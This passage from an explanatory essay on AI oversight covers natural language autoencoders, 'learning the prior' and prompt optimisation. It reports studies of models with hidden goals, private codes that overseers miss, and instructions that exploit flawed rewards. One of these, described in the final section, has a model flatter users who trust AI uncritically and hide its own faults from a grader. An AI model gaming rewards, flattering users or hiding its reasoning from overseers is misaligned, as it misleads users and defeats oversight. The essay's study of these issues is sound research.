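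This is because changing one word moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, while the reconstruction was already about 22 degrees from the real activation. The judge also had access to that activation, which a person reading the description would not have.

Denamganaï's test assumes that the original description is true, which could make the result look worse than it is. If "trademark" was already wrong, the judge was choosing between two false claims and could only guess. This may have happened often, given how many claims were false in the other Qwen experiment.

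These findings are still a problem for questions like the one about the diamond in the vault. "The diamond is on the pedestal" and "a fake diamond is on the pedestal" share a theme and nearly all their words. An overseer reading for themes would learn only that the model is processing something about a diamond, which they already knew.

All these tests also concern claims about the text the target model read, which people can check against that text. Claims about what the model plans or has concluded are harder to check. Anthropic recommends confirming such claims by other methods, and in its case studies the researchers could do so by looking at training data or changing activations. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice helps least with a production model that has a hidden goal, which is when overseers need it most, because they have no record of that goal to compare with the description.

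### Is the describer guessing from the input?

A description of an activation may convey only what was in the input and what the describing model already knows. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) calls information privileged if someone could get it by inspecting the target model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Suppose the target model reads a sentence about Alice, and the describing model reports which country she comes from. The country may have been in the target's activations, or the describing model may have recovered only Alice's name from them and answered from its own knowledge.

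Li and colleagues tested two methods older than NLAs on questions such as which currency a country uses. They compared these methods with the same language model reading only the original text and the question. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of question.

| Source of the answer | Llama 3.1 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, with a describer trained for the task | 64% | 61% |
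| Activations, with an untrained describer | 38% | 27% |
| The text alone | 64% | 68% |

The activations gave no advantage. Li and colleagues then trained a model to recover the original text from Llama's activations and passed the recovered text to a model that had never received activations. On four of the six kinds of question, this method did at least as well as the trained describer. When they also gave the describer knowledge that the target lacked, it often made up answers from its own knowledge, so those descriptions were false of the target.

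These results show that the benchmarks were poor tests of privileged information, since the text alone was enough to answer the questions. Activations may still contain information that the text doesn't. The NLA verbaliser also never receives the text, although it can evidently recover some of it, because its descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences.

A better test uses information that isn't in the text. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from those of models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, and had an NLA describe the difference. The NLA recovered the word for most of the models. Both models process the same input, so the subtraction should remove much of what comes from the text. This is therefore fairly good evidence that NLAs can describe something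 a model has learned.

The experiment on hidden motives gives similar but weaker support. The motive wasn't in the prompts, and the NLA's training texts didn't mention it. But the researchers made the verbaliser from a copy of the model with the motive, so it could have reported the motive from knowledge in its own parameters, even if the activation didn't contain it. That would be good enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether the model has a hidden motive, but not for one who wants to know whether the motive influenced a particular answer.

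Using a copy of the target model as the describer may also have advantages. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their own features and the causes of their outputs, using the results of other interpretability methods as the right answers. The models could explain new cases to some extent, which seems to be partly because they have access to their own internals. A describer that shares the target's knowledge can't add facts the target never learned, but it can still mention facts the target didn't use.

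### Codes that readers miss

Another objection is that the verbaliser and the reconstructor could develop a private code, because they train together and any wording that helps the reconstructor improves their score, whatever it means to people. An overseer would then read a sensible paragraph without seeing that its wording conveyed something else to the reconstructor.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by changing the wording of the descriptions while keeping their meaning. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points and translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the effect didn't grow during training. Denamganaï had an outside model rewrite descriptions from the released Qwen NLA. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction by only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description, while shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. Most of the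 information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But about one rewrite in 20 moved the reconstruction by more than 25%, and nothing in the text showed which ones would.

Paraphrasing can't detect a code that relies on a description's meaning rather than its wording. If a verbaliser always wrote "a book about gardening" for a recipe, a reconstructor could learn that this phrase means a recipe, and translating the description into French would preserve the code. The NLA that started from false summaries may work partly this way, because its false statements may follow patterns that the reconstructor can learn.

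To detect such codes, Dingeto used simple artificial texts whose content was known exactly, and looked for false claims that the reconstruction depended on. Such claims appeared in all five ordinary training runs. Dingeto then replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on this verbaliser's output. On the parts of the text with codes, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. This is a better test than paraphrasing, but it requires knowing which claims are true.

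Dingeto proposes changing the target model instead of the describer. While the target trains, extra outputs learn to read chosen facts from its activations, which rewards the target for keeping those facts easy to read. The codes then disappeared on the artificial texts. With Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text, the new NLA stated the chosen facts correctly less than half the time. But a separate reader of the activations could tell the NLA's true claims from its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, up from 0.82 without the extra training.

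This is a promising way to check facts that developers can specify in advance, such as whether a certain word occurred in the text. It needs correct answers during training, so developers can't apply it directly to regularities that nobody knows. For those, an overseer has only the description and whatever experiments they can think of.

### Knowledge without words

NLAs learn to write from human text and from another language model's summaries, so they may be unable to express knowledge that people lack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that some information may be "unverbalizable". Their example is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, which the model may be unable to describe even when other techniques can detect it.

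They reply that this hasn't been an obvious barrier in their audits. Sentences are also more flexible than a fixed list of features, because we can combine familiar words to describe unfamiliar things. But the audits mostly turned up things with ordinary names, such as tests, rewards and the Russian language. Success with these is weak evidence about whether sentences can capture regularities in protein folding that no biologist has described.

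The part of the activation that an NLA fails to reconstruct doesn't settle the question either. An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, which could include knowledge that people have no words for, but could just as well be ordinary details that didn't fit into a short description. People may also misunderstand the words that account for the other 70%, as the false descriptions showed.

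Coining words might help, but a new word starts out like a private code, as text that only the two models can interpret. It helps people only if they can learn to use it. The penalty that keeps an NLA's writing close to ordinary summaries makes private codes less likely, but it probably makes useful new expressions less likely too.

Models that don't use language pose a further difficulty, because an NLA's verbaliser is a copy of its target, and a copy of AlphaZero or of a protein model can't write English. A separate language model would have to learn to read the activations. When Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues had Ministral describe Llama's activations, accuracy on the currency questions fell from 79% to zero. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports success with a small language model that reads larger ones, so the describer doesn't have to be a copy, but both models in such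 a pair have learned from human text. To start an NLA for a protein model in the usual way, someone would first have to write thousands of reasonable guesses about what the model had detected in each protein, and nobody knows what to write for the regularities that matter most here.

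## Choosing a hypothesis by plausibility and fit

Learning the prior sidesteps the question of whether a description is faithful to a model, because people apply the hypothesis themselves.

### A few pages instead of all the data

*Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) starts from easier versions of the problem, in which a person decides how the lessons of the past apply to the future. Suppose D contains forecasting questions from the last few years, with their outcomes, and D* contains questions about the coming years. If both sets are small, a person can study D and then answer D* without any machine learning. If D is small but D* is large, the person can answer a random sample of D*, and a model can learn to imitate those answers on the rest.

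This breaks down when D has billions of cases, because nobody can read them all. But a person can still read a few pages. Christiano therefore searches for the pages, Z, that would make the best background reading, and gives each candidate the score

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

The sum runs over all cases in D, where x is a question and y its known answer. Prior(Z) is the human prior, and P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person assigns to the known answer when taking Z as given. The candidate with the highest score is Z*.

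*Notes on Learning the Prior* derives this score by taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule and leaving out P(D). If the cases are independent given Z, P(D | Z) is a product with one factor per case, and its logarithm is a sum. This independence makes the scheme practical because people only have to think about one case at a time. It also requires Z to contain anything that connects the cases, which will matter in the husky example.

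David Krueger, commenting on *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, asked why not just ask people what they believe after seeing the dataset D, instead of collecting the prior and the likelihood separately. Barnes replied that people can't update on all of D, but they can judge how plausible one hypothesis is, or how likely one case is under that hypothesis, and a computer can then do the enormous amount of addition.

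### From judgements to answers

In Barnes's version, the whole procedure goes as follows:

1. People judge how plausible various hypotheses are, and a model learns to imitate their judgements.
2. People look at single cases from D and judge how probable each answer would be if a given hypothesis were true. Another model learns to imitate these judgements.
3. A search tries out many hypotheses, using the two models to compute each one's score.
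4. As the search moves on to new hypotheses, people judge some of those as well, and the developers retrain both models.
5. People use the winning hypothesis, Z*, to answer a sample of D*.
6. A model learns to imitate these answers and then answers the rest of D*.

The retraining in step 4 matters because a model that has learned to imitate people's opinions of ordinary instructions may badly misjudge a strange one, and a search for the highest score will tend to find hypotheses that the model overrates. Christiano points out that the imitation only has to be accurate for hypotheses close to the current one, which may not be much harder than imitating people who have no Z.

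The known answers in D affect only the choice of Z. Every model in the procedure learns to imitate people, and the developers use each one on the same kind of case it learned from. People generalise from snow to grass in step 5. Whether their answers there deserve trust is a separate problem. Barnes notes that the procedure is easiest to analyse if the models can imitate most of what people do. With weaker models, the answers for D* would depend partly on the models' limitations.

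Few people could assign a page of text a prior probability as specific as 10^−40. Barnes would ask people to compare two hypotheses, or two cases, and then fit a score to their choices. Christiano suggests asking for the ratio between two priors, which is enough because multiplying every prior by the same constant doesn't change which hypothesis is chosen.

A plausibility ratio contains more information than a choice between two hypotheses. If people always choose the wolf-like dog over the white pixels, we can't tell whether they find it a thousand or a million times more plausible. The difference matters because the search weighs the prior against the fit by adding them.

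### How 332 photographs overturn the sensible rule

Suppose people find the wolf-like dog rule 1,000 times more plausible than the white-pixel rule before they look at D. Suppose also that they give each correct label a probability of 0.95 if they accept the wolf rule and 0.97 if they accept the white-pixel rule. These numbers are invented, but the small difference is realistic, because people looking for a wolf-like dog will sometimes hesitate over a malamute, while anyone can see whether the ground is white.

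After n photographs, the wolf rule's lead in the score, using natural logarithms, is

log 1,000 − n × log(0.97 / 0.95) ≈ 6.91 − 0.0208 × n

| Photographs in D | Advantage of the white pixels in fit | Overall result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Wolf rule leads by 1,000 to 1 |
| 100 | 8 to 1 | Wolf rule leads by about 125 to 1 |
| 332 | 1,009 to 1 | White pixels lead, barely |
| 1,000 | 1.1 billion to 1 | White pixels lead by about 1.1 million to 1 |

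People state their prior once, but the evidence from fit accumulates with every photograph. Each additional factor of ten in the prior keeps the wolf rule ahead for only about 110 more photographs. Even if people found the rule a million times more plausible, it would lose after 663 photographs, far fewer than a serious image collection contains.

Barnes's example avoids this problem because both rules fit D equally well, but an exact tie is a special case. Shortcuts are often slightly more reliable within D than the real pattern, which is why learning systems learn them.

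### Putting the snow into the hypothesis

The arithmetic is correct, so the fault must lie in the hypotheses. The wolf rule contains nothing about snow, although snow really does help to predict the labels in D. We can add it:

*A husky is a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog. In this collection, the huskies were photographed on snow and the other dogs were not.*

Someone who accepts this can use the snow to label the photographs in D, so they should do at least as well as someone with the white-pixel rule. I'll assume 0.97 for them too. The sentence about the collection makes the hypothesis less plausible beforehand, since most collections aren't like that. If it makes the hypothesis 50 times less plausible (another invented number), the combined hypothesis still starts out 20 times more plausible than the white-pixel rule, and that ratio stays the same however large D becomes. The combined hypothesis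 overtakes the plain wolf rule after 188 photographs.

People know that the photographs in D* come from somewhere else, so they ignore the snow and look at the dog. The restriction to "this collection" is essential, because a hypothesis that huskies are wolf-like dogs that live on snow might fit D just as well but would lead people to doubt that a dog on a lawn is a husky.

The combined hypothesis also corrects a mistake about independence. The photographer may have visited all the husky breeders in winter, which would put every husky in D on snow. Someone judging the photographs one at a time under the plain wolf rule cannot take this into account, so they count each snowy photograph as new evidence for the white pixels, although one coincidence explains them all. Once Z includes the coincidence, the scheme counts its improbability only once, in the prior.

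The same fix works for the skin lesions with ink around them. Z can include the very plausible statement "Doctors draw on the lesions they already suspect", which removes the ink rule's advantage while still treating the ink as informative.

The scheme requires a person or a search procedure to propose the coincidence as a possible explanation. People can propose snow, photographers or doctors' pens because they know about them. But if a shortcut in protein data comes from an unnoticed quirk of a laboratory instrument, there may be no candidate hypothesis that mentions the quirk. The scheme would then choose between a shortcut and an incomplete truth, and more data would favour the shortcut.

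### One best guess or a statement of uncertainty

In Barnes's husky example, Z* is a single set of instructions, which people treat as true. Statisticians call such a choice a maximum a posteriori estimate, meaning the most probable hypothesis given the data. Christiano intended a richer Z, which can contain statements such as "R0 is uniform between 2 and 3", where R0 is the average number of people each infected person infects at the start of an epidemic. Such a Z describes how likely various possibilities are instead of picking one.

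The two accounts differ mostly in presentation. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Barnes also said that the scheme isn't meant to produce a point estimate, and the appendix to her article treats Z as a distribution over hypotheses. *Notes on Learning the Prior* nevertheless sticks with the single best guess, on the grounds that it is hard to see how anything else follows from the concrete descriptions of the scheme. Christiano's post also describes the result as the set of assumptions and estimates that works best on past data, which sounds a lot like a best guess.

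A best guess and a statement of uncertainty can give quite different results. If only the two original rules are considered, then after 300 photographs of dogs the wolf rule is 1.9 times as probable as the white-pixel rule. A best guess would include only the wolf rule and wouldn't show that another 32 photographs would reverse the choice. A statement of uncertainty would give the wolf rule 66% and the white-pixel rule 34%, so a person using it would know to be careful with huskies on grass.

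If Z is a distribution q over hypotheses h, its score needs a different first term:

score(q) = − KL(q ‖ prior) + Σ q(h) × log P(D | h)

KL(q ‖ prior) = Σ q(h) × log(q(h) / prior(h))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior. The distribution with the highest score is the one that Bayes' rule gives. Barnes states this correspondence in her appendix, but the formula there has a plus sign in front of the divergence, which would reward Z for moving away from what people believe.

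The correspondence also depends on how people judge the fit. The formula averages the logarithms for the separate hypotheses. If people instead blend the hypotheses first and then give one probability for each label, the best q can be different. Suppose one hypothesis is that a coin always lands heads, another is that it always lands tails, and half of the flips in D are heads. The data refute both, but a person who gives each hypothesis 50% will predict every flip with probability 0.5, which looks like a respectable fit. This matters in practice because the natural way to run the experiment is to ask a person for a single probability.

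Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, tried a version of the idea with language models in place of people. One model applies a written hypothesis to each case, and another rewrites the hypothesis based on the errors. They keep several hypotheses and combine their predictions by vote. The more elaborate of their two methods gives more weight to hypotheses that fit recent cases better.

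In one task, the hidden rule was that a string of digits is labeled 1 if its digits add up to an even number. This method found the rule and reached 100% accuracy in every run. When the researchers let five independent searches vote equally, accuracy averaged only 67.2%, because searches that had found a wrong rule outvoted those that had found the right one. Disagreement between the hypotheses also flagged uncertain cases, and a reader can look up what they disagree about. This may be the most useful part for an overseer, who can tell from two surviving hypotheses that differ over grass which photographs to collect next.

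### Could the facts hide in the predictor?

The model that imitates people's predictions, which Christiano calls f, is a large neural network. In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner worried that f could store knowledge about the data in its parameters. Z would then be a harmless-looking text, while the real knowledge would be stored in a network nobody can read.

Christiano replied that this would not help f in training, because f learns to predict what a person would say given Z, not the truth. Suppose Z doesn't mention huskies and f recognises one anyway. A person with the same Z would have been unsure, so f's confident answer counts as an error. Knowledge about huskies can improve the score only if it is in Z, where it changes what people say. Christiano also expects Z to stay readable, because its only use is to help people make predictions.

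This is a good account of what training rewards, but it is less reassuring about what training produces. The developers can compare f with real people only on the hypotheses and cases that people have judged, while the search covers many more and keeps whichever hypothesis scores best. A hypothesis could therefore win because errors in f raise its score. Asking people to judge the hypotheses that currently score highest, as in step 4, should catch many such errors, and before using Z* one could check that real people do as well with it on D as f predicted.

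Imitation has other familiar weaknesses. Christiano told a commenter that an image classifier made this way would still fall for adversarial examples, pictures with small changes designed to fool it, for the same reason that existing classifiers do. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that the scheme doesn't seem to do much about the worry that a network might develop its own goals and imitate people only while that serves those goals.

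### People as judges of plausibility

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that the method relies too heavily on the human prior. He argued that only the prior stops Z from filling up with specific facts about the world, and that people are bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements. He sees people's difficulty with priors as the main reason we need science.

The choice of hypothesis can depend heavily on the prior. Suppose Z lists the correct label for every photograph in D. People who accept the list will predict D perfectly, so no hypothesis can fit D better, but the list is useless for D*. If half the photographs show huskies, a person who knows nothing else should give a list of n labels a prior of about 1 in 2^n. The list then scores the same as guessing without a hypothesis, and any decent rule scores higher.

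But people don't think in such numbers. Suppose someone never assigns a prior below one in a million, so they give the list that prior and the wolf rule one in ten. If the wolf rule gives each label a probability of 0.95, the list becomes more probable than the wolf rule once D has 225 photographs. The correct prior for a list of that length is around 10^−68. A sensible person can make this mistake just by treating "extremely implausible" as a single category.

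Barnes agreed that people aren't necessarily great at this, but argued that no available prior is better than the best one they can produce with AI assistance. If they conclude that the neural network's prior is better than theirs, they can use that. In her view, science mostly consists of collecting data and measuring the likelihood, but it still needs a prior, because infinitely many theories fit any data and scientists prefer the simple and elegant ones. She added that people don't have to produce the number themselves, since it can be enough to judge whether a change to Z makes it more or less plausible. She wasn't sure how much of an obstacle this would be in practice.

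Judging changes should help with the list of labels, because each label is added without a reason, and someone asked about that one addition can sensibly answer "half as plausible as before". The reply about borrowing the network's prior is weaker. People would have to know when the network's prior is better than their own, and they have little basis for judging that on a subject nobody understands. Even grandmasters' instincts misled them in the AlphaZero puzzles.

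The scheme treats a surprising truth and an attractive shortcut in much the same way, because both start out implausible and gain on their rivals with every case in D. A stronger prior delays the acceptance of both. The hypothesis about the snowy collection avoids this problem by explaining why the shortcut works, and people will need to find similar explanations for many shortcuts that are less obvious than snow.

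On AXRP, Barnes described an even more awkward candidate, the instruction to copy the output of a big neural network. This hypothesis gets all the answers in D right, but the overseer still has to trust a network on D*. She wants the human prior to penalize it, so that a hypothesis that makes any of the network's knowledge explicit will beat one that makes none of it explicit, but she found it unclear how to arrange this.

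People have good reason to trust a network that has done well on thousands of cases, but that performance already counts toward the fit and should not also raise the prior. To state a proper prior, people would have to imagine being handed this particular network, out of all possible ones, before anyone had tried it on D. It would then deserve about as much confidence as the list of labels. Keeping the prior separate from the fit takes discipline, especially if the raters know where the network came from.

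### Learning a prior from how people generalise

People may not need to rate hypotheses, because a prior can be inferred from how they extend examples to new cases. Ellis (2023) did this in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, using data from the Number Game, in which people see a few numbers that belong to a hidden concept and rate how likely other numbers are to belong to it. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, people are almost certain that the other powers of two belong, think 24 is possible and consider 23 extremely unlikely.

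In Ellis's method, a language model proposes descriptions of the examples, such as "powers of two" or "even numbers". It also translates each description into a small program that lists the numbers from 1 to 100 that fit the description. If m numbers fit, each example among them has a likelihood of roughly 1/m. There are seven powers of two and 50 even numbers, so four examples that fit both descriptions favour "powers of two" over "even numbers" by (50/7)^4, or about 2,600 to 1.

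By the same calculation, "the numbers 2, 8, 16 and 64" fits about nine times better than "powers of two". Like the list of labels, it has the better fit, and only the prior can make it less probable than "powers of two". Ellis turned each description into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and gave each number a weight in the prior. He then adjusted the weights until the method's predictions matched the average ratings of eight people. With 50 to 100 proposed descriptions, the method's predictions very closely matched ratings he had held back. A prior taken directly from a language model gave only a decent match. The prior fitted to people also improved average accuracy on learning problems with right answers.

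This suggests that researchers can extract a usable human prior from judgements that people find easy, but the result comes from a tiny world in which people have strong and sensible intuitions. People may not generalise about protein folding in a way worth copying. Code also supplied the likelihood, so the experiment doesn't show how well people apply a hypothesis.

More recent methods that search for good texts tend to leave out human plausibility. *BayesPO* (2026), which searches for prompts (written instructions for a language model), adds a log prior to a log likelihood, as Christiano does. But its prior is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt as text, which favours fluent instructions over gibberish. "If there is snow, label it a husky" is fluent, so there is no reason to expect such a prior to rate it 1,000 times less probable than the wolf-like dog hypothesis.

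Zhang and colleagues don't score the prior at all. They can't calculate how probable their language model finds an entire hypothesis, so one of their methods accepts a rewritten text with probability

min(1, P(batch | new text) / P(batch | old text))

where the batch is a small set of labelled cases. Bayes' rule would also require the ratio of the priors. Without it, plausibility matters only through what the model happens to propose. If it proposed both husky rules and they fitted equally well, nothing in this formula would favour the dog. These methods borrow the form of learning the prior, but they lack the ingredient that was supposed to make it safe.

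### The cost of the search

Developers will use the scheme only if it doesn't take far more resources than fitting a network to D and hoping it generalizes well. Christiano lists several reasons why it might. Finding Z* could be much harder than training an ordinary predictor, and learning to predict people's answers for any given Z could be harder than learning to predict answers outright. The two also have to happen together, because the search relies on f, and f has to stay accurate for each new Z the search reaches.

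Text makes this worse. Ordinary training can compute which way to adjust each parameter, but no such calculation exists for changing the words of a long document, so a search has to try changes and see whether they help. Christiano and Barnes both suggest having people write hypotheses, or edit existing ones, and training a model to imitate their exploration. The search could then be limited to texts this model might write, which should be a much smaller and more sensible space than all possible texts. Christiano hopes this would be easier than searching over neural networks directly, and finds that plausible.

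Small experiments support the idea that good proposals matter. Ellis's method predicted poorly when it proposed hypotheses without using the example numbers, because there are too many possible concepts to guess at random. When it based its proposals on the examples, it did better with about 100 hypotheses than an older system did with 10,000.

Even informed proposals can be erratic. Zhang and colleagues ran the simple version of their search, which accepts every rewrite, 15 times on the same straight-line prediction problem, and the average squared error on new cases ranged from 1.08 to 48.30. On a task where the rule was whether a number contains a zero, final accuracy ranged from 32% to 100% across runs. A bad rewrite can replace a good hypothesis, and the simple version has no mechanism for restoring it. Rejecting most of the rewrites that fit worse raised accuracy on the digit-sum task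 by 22 percentage points. The answers to these problems fit into a sentence, so a search over hypotheses several pages long about economics or biology would presumably be far less stable.

Christiano was fairly optimistic in 2020 that researchers could solve the technical problems unless they turned out to be impossible. Barnes was more reserved a year later, saying on AXRP that they had no approach in mind that seemed like it would work, only versions that would do the right thing with unlimited resources.

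Even if this method succeeds, a person with a few pages of background may still forecast worse than someone who has spent years practising on D, and either may do worse than a network. To compete, Z would probably have to be much too long for one person to read, which would make it harder to search for Z and to judge its plausibility.

### Rewarding explanations that sound right

Given these difficulties, Ngo asked about a simpler plan, in which an oracle (a model that answers questions) is trained to predict the future and explain its reasoning. Training would reward correct predictions and penalise explanations that sound suspicious. This plan also combines fit with human plausibility, and it needs no search over texts.

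Barnes replied that nothing in this plan makes the oracle explain the reasoning it used to predict, so we couldn't infer from a sensible explanation how it will behave on new questions. In learning the prior, people make the predictions using Z, so a Z that doesn't contain the knowledge won't score well.

Sanghyeon Seo, another commenter, gave an example of predicting who wins a war from the number of soldiers. In the past, an army of 50 beat an army of 5, and an army of 150 beat an army of 15. The next war is between armies of 50 and 10. One explanation of the past wars is that the larger army wins. Another is that an army with an even number of soldiers beats one with an odd number. A third is that an army wins if it is exactly ten times as large as its opponent. All three fit the past wars, but only the first predicts a winner for the next one, because both armies have an even number of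 soldiers and one is only five times as large as the other.

Ngo's oracle could rely on the ratio of exactly ten while explaining that larger armies win. It would receive full reward because its predictions about the past would be right and its explanation would sound fine, but its prediction for the next war would be no better than a random guess. In learning the prior, if "the larger army wins" is the selected hypothesis, people read it and predict that the side with 50 will win.

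The experiments with natural language autoencoders suggest that Barnes's concern is realistic, since training rewarded descriptions that were almost entirely false. A developer might still prefer the oracle because it can use everything it has learned, including what no explanation mentions. With the mug shots, the features people had named left out about half of what the network had learned. Someone who insists that people be able to make the predictions from a text has to find a way to write that half down or give it up.

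## Learning by rewriting instructions instead of weights

Prompt optimisation searches over readable text, and it already works on ordinary tasks. Developers leave a language model's weights (its parameters) unchanged and look for instructions that improve its answers. Whatever the system learns from the labelled set D is then in the instructions, where people can read it. The search resembles the one in learning the prior, except that no person rates how plausible the text is, and a language model rather than a person applies it.

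### The GEPA loop

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a search in which one language model, the executor, does the task and another, the optimiser, rewrites its instructions. It works roughly like this:

1. The developers write a short first set of instructions and split D into cases for learning and cases for comparing candidates.
2. The program picks one of the candidates it has kept so far, and the executor uses it on a few of the learning cases.
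3. A scoring program grades the answers and, where it can, adds written feedback, such as the error message from code that failed to run.
4. The optimiser reads the instructions, the executor's reasoning and answers, and the feedback. It works out what went wrong and writes new instructions.
5. The executor tries the new instructions on the same few cases. If the score improves, the program keeps them and scores them on all the comparison cases.
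6. When the budget of attempts runs out, the candidate with the best average on the comparison cases wins.

If the program always rewrites the best candidate in step 2, it tends to get stuck on one strategy. GEPA instead keeps every candidate that has the top score on at least one comparison case, drops those that another candidate beats overall, and picks at random among the rest, favouring candidates that lead on many cases. On four tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always rewriting the best.

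In one task, the executor had to answer questions that require several documents. Its initial instructions told it only to write a search query. The final instructions included the observation that the missing document is often about something broader than the first document. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the whole region, the next search should be for the region. A person could judge whether this observation is plausible and use it in their own searches, so it is a readable hypothesis.

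### Words against weights

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Reinforcement learning had 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA had about 1,800 to 7,100.

| Task | Score before | After reinforcement learning | After GEPA |
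|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Getting help from another model without revealing private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Mixed maths problems | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Competition maths problems | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |

On the competition problems, the rewritten instructions gained 4.7 points, about 44% of the 10.7 points gained by reinforcement learning, though this percentage is rough because the test had only 30 problems. GEPA scored higher than reinforcement learning on each of the other five tasks, and reinforcement learning slightly lowered the score for following precise instructions. This suggests that the trained model was a poor estimate of what there was to learn.

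GEPA's optimiser also had the advantage that it could read error messages and other feedback, whereas reinforcement learning received only a score. This advantage is unrelated to whether words are a good way to store knowledge. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) treats the quality of feedback, the number of attempts needed and the range of behaviour a method can reach as separate explanations that researchers still have to test. It also cites studies in which simpler prompt searches or changes to the weights did better on some tasks.

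### Which parts of learning the prior are missing

*BayesPO*, the prompt search that adds a log prior to a log likelihood, comes closer to Christiano's scheme than GEPA does.

| Part | Learning the prior | GEPA | BayesPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Text that helps people predict | Instructions for a language model | Instructions for a language model, mostly 20 tokens long |
| Fit to D | Probability that people give the known answers | Average score of the model's answers | Probability that the model gives the known answers |
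| Prior | People's judgement of plausibility | None in the score | Probability of the text according to a language model |
| Who answers D* | People, then a model that imitates them | The language model | The language model |

People can read the final text and reject it, but the search may already have discarded a more sensible candidate because it fitted the data slightly less well.

BayesPO's results show what can go wrong without human judgement. BayesPO used six labelled examples for each of 24 small tasks. Average test accuracy rose from 60.0% to 63.2%, but on a task that involved selecting the words in a category, accuracy fell from 81% to 49% even though the score that the search was optimising improved. In another task, the executor had to find the words in a sentence that start with a given letter. The search replaced "an input sentence" with "selected SMS", and accuracy dropped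 from 33% to 14%. A person rating the instruction's plausibility would have questioned the reference to text messages.

In a stranger case, the task was to name the larger of two animals. The search started with instructions to return the more intelligent animal, which gave 51% accuracy. It ended with instructions to take two *numbers* and find the more significant one, which gave 66%, perhaps because the new wording made the form of the answer clearer. A person who had only this text would not know what to do with a horse and a goat, so the text would be a poor way to learn the prior.

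### Text that works for the wrong reasons

Christiano expects Z to stay readable because its only use is to help people. Prompt optimisation has no such safeguard. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) took 371 question-answer pairs and searched for a text that would make a small language model give each answer. When the search considered only the probability of the answer, it found strings of tokens that were close to gibberish but often worked better than the real question. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a prior over the prompt text.

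Adding fluency to the score didn't fix this for the older search methods when they started from random tokens. Nando Tezoh and colleagues got readable text by starting from a question written by a model that works backwards from answers, then accepting or rejecting small edits according to Bayes' rule. The readable questions fit slightly worse here, making the answers a little less probable than the real questions did. Readability depended on the search procedure as well as the score.

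GEPA mostly avoids gibberish because its optimiser writes in ordinary prose, but ordinary prose can affect a model in ways a reader wouldn't guess. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score to search for instructions that contained everything a model needed but made it perform worse. The search added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to a short note on how to format the answer. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition problems fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model copied the note's placeholder instead of replacing it with an answer. A human reviewer would probably have thought the trivia odd but harmless.

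Wahi's main caution about learning stored in text is that limiting the number of words a search may edit doesn't limit how much behaviour can change. People can easily see what was edited, but a one-line change can alter behaviour a great deal, while a long addition may do almost nothing.

Some evidence suggests that most of the benefit comes from the ordinary meaning of the words. Instructions that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from another company, by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for instructions written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. That would be surprising if the instructions relied on meanings specific to one model. But transfer between models doesn't prove that people would understand the text in the same way, since "lack" also worked on a second model as a request for short answers.

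### Reading the exploit in the instructions

The rule that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning is called the reward function. If it has a flaw, the model can learn to exploit the flaw instead of doing the task, and the strategy is then somewhere in its weights. In *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll tested whether prompt optimisation would put such strategies into words. They used GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards:

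- **Hinted questions.** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward favoured following the hint.
- **Selective flattery.** Simulated users described mistaken or speculative beliefs. The reward favoured agreeing with users who trusted AI advice uncritically, but not with sceptical ones.
- **Self-criticism.** The model built chains of linked words and then had to criticise its own work. The grader could read the criticism, so admitting a fault could cost reward.

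The researchers compared instructions and trained models that exploited the flaws about equally often. They checked whether the instructions described the strategy and whether the trained models mentioned it in the reasoning they wrote before answering. In all three tasks, a clear majority of the instructions that caused frequent exploitation described the strategy, while the trained models mentioned it less consistently.

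The difference was clearest with flattery. One set of optimised instructions told the executor to find out from records of earlier conversations whether a user checks advice with professionals, then debunk the user's beliefs if so and confirm them if not. The trained models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't share a user's belief, but they very rarely mentioned treating trusting users differently.

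This comparison favours prompt optimisation, because Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks in which a model can exploit the flaw without reasoning about it in writing. They note that exploiting a flawed coding test usually requires planning, which tends to show up in written reasoning. Even in coding tasks, though, an overseer would need to read the strategy only once, because the instructions apply to every case. Written reasoning covers one case at a time and may not reveal how the model will behave on a rare input.

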